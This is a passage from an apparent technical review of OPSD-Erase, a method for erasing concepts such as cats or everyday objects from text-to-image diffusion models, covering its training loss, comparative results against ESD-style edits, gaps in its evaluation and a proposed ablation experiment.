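which is 1/16 when one layer does everything and 1 when all contribute equally. Erasure of celebrities was concentrated in fewer layers than erasure of objects and styles, and concepts with a wider spread tended to leave more of the target behind. "Dog" was more spread out than "corgi". This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that broad everyday concepts are hard to erase.

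### Training on the edited model's own pictures

Zheng and colleagues argue that many edits fail because they use the wrong half-finished pictures for training. If those pictures are half-finished cats from the unedited model, the edited model may soon produce half-finished pictures that are no longer quite cats, which it wasn't trained on. Small errors can then accumulate until a cat reappears.

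The OPSD-Erase method uses three kinds of prompt. For an edit that turns cats into dogs, an erase prompt might be "a small cat on a chair". The matching safe target, "a small dog on a chair", changes only the animal. Anchor prompts, such as "a teapot on a table", describe unrelated things that should stay as they are.

In each round, the current edited model starts from noise and runs all ten training steps on an erase prompt, saving the latent $x_j$ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same latents with the safe target. If $\mu(x_j, c)$ is the next latent that a model computes from $x_j$ under prompt $c$, the erasure loss is

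$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_\theta(x_j, c_{\text{erase}}) - \mu_{\theta^*}(x_j, c_{\text{safe}}) \rVert^2 .$$

For anchor prompts, both models receive the same prompt, so the loss penalises any change. Training uses equal numbers of erase and anchor prompts and updates small adapters in the attention layers. It treats the saved latents as fixed, so each update corrects single steps without tracing errors back through the whole run. Because it samples repeatedly, this method needs more compute than simpler edits.

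To test their explanation, Zheng and colleagues sampled from several edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step they measured how far the latent had moved from the unedited model's latent for the same noise and prompt. They also measured the mismatch between the edited model's next step and the one the unedited model would take under the safe target. With Ablating Concepts, which trains on a fixed collection from the unedited model, the mismatch grew as the latents moved away. The mismatch was substantial throughout for UCE and SPM, and small for OPSD-Erase.

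The probe measures nearly the same quantity that OPSD-Erase minimises, so OPSD-Erase's low score is unsurprising. The probe also counts any departure from the safe target as a mismatch, so an edit that turned every cat into an empty chair would have a large mismatch and no leakage. With Ablating Concepts, for example, the mismatch grew, but cats appeared in only 1% of images from newly worded English prompts, the same rate as with OPSD-Erase.

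The probe also leaves out ESD and Receler, the most relevant rivals, which already take their training latents from the model being edited. Training on such latents therefore isn't new, and ESD leaks too much for it to be enough on its own. Zheng and colleagues don't report an experiment that changes only where OPSD-Erase's latents come from.

### Ten objects in one model

In their hardest test with everyday objects, Zheng and colleagues erased ten objects together from Z-Image, using 1,000 training prompts per object. The table gives occurrence rates in percent, as judged by a vision-language model. The ESD-style edit is their adaptation of ESD to Z-Image.

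| Erased object | Safe target | Unedited | ESD-style | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Apple | 98 | 16 | 0 |
| Basketball | Tennis ball | 97 | 25 | 0 |
| Candle | Flashlight | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| Cat | Dog | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | Bicycle | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Snowman | Stone carving | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Spoon | Chopstick | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| Succulent | Cactus | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Umbrella | Sword | 100 | 50 | 0 |
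| Wine | Milk | 76 | 11 | 0 |

The model also kept its general abilities after OPSD-Erase. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects a prompt asks for, it scored 61.21 before the edit, 60.07 after OPSD-Erase and 15.24 after the ESD-style edit. When the ten objects were erased one after another, none of them returned and the GenEval score was 61.58. These results are much better than those of the ESD-style edit. The unedited model drew nearly all the objects, so its own failures can't explain the zero return rates. If each zero comes from 100 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

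General scores can miss serious damage. After the ESD-style edit, DPG, another test of how well pictures follow prompts, fell only from 86.31 to 82.85 while GenEval collapsed. Both tests average over many subjects. If 2% of GenEval's prompts asked for objects closely related to the erased ones and the edited model failed every one, the score would fall from 61.21 to about 60, roughly the change Zheng and colleagues measured. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the score couldn't rule it out.

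The study doesn't directly measure the effect on those relatives. An edit that turns cats into dogs might also turn lynxes and tigers into dogs, and anchors such as rabbits and teapots would do little to prevent it. The edit might also miss kittens, which should probably disappear too. Counting cats in images from prompts that say "cat" doesn't show whether "a kitten in a basket" still produces a kitten.

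The cat experiment also doesn't test prompts that describe a cat without naming it, for example by its whiskers and purr. All of its new English and Chinese wordings use the animal's name. The study doesn't test for latent knowledge either. A model that has learnt to follow the steps for generating a dog when prompted with "cat" may still be able to complete half a picture of a cat, and Zheng and colleagues note that they didn't test picture inputs or editing tools.

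### Which change does the work?

OPSD-Erase shares several features with the other methods. It trains on many prompts, uses the same context on both sides of each pair, as Diversified Unlearning does, and mostly redirects objects to the kind of siblings SELECT looks for. Its success could come from any of these features, from the anchors, or from the saved latents.

An experiment with eight edited models could separate the effects of the main candidate changes. The researcher would erase cats from eight copies of one generator, one for each combination of three choices: the training prompts (the bare name or 1,000 varied prompts), the substitute (an empty prompt or "dog"), and the source of the latents (the frozen or the edited model). All eight would use the same anchors and the same number of updates. If erasure held in new sentences only for the models trained on varied prompts, the extra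 computation needed to sample from the edited model would be hard to justify.

The test prompts should include names, new sentences and descriptions without the name, along with kittens, lynxes and tigers, and the researcher should decide beforehand which of these should disappear. A ninth model, trained on the varied prompts plus a few hundred descriptions that never say "cat", would address the gap found with Mario. Those descriptions would need their own substitutes. For "a small whiskered pet asleep on a windowsill", the safe target could be a dog asleep in the same place, but training on too many such pairs might make the model draw every small pet as a dog.
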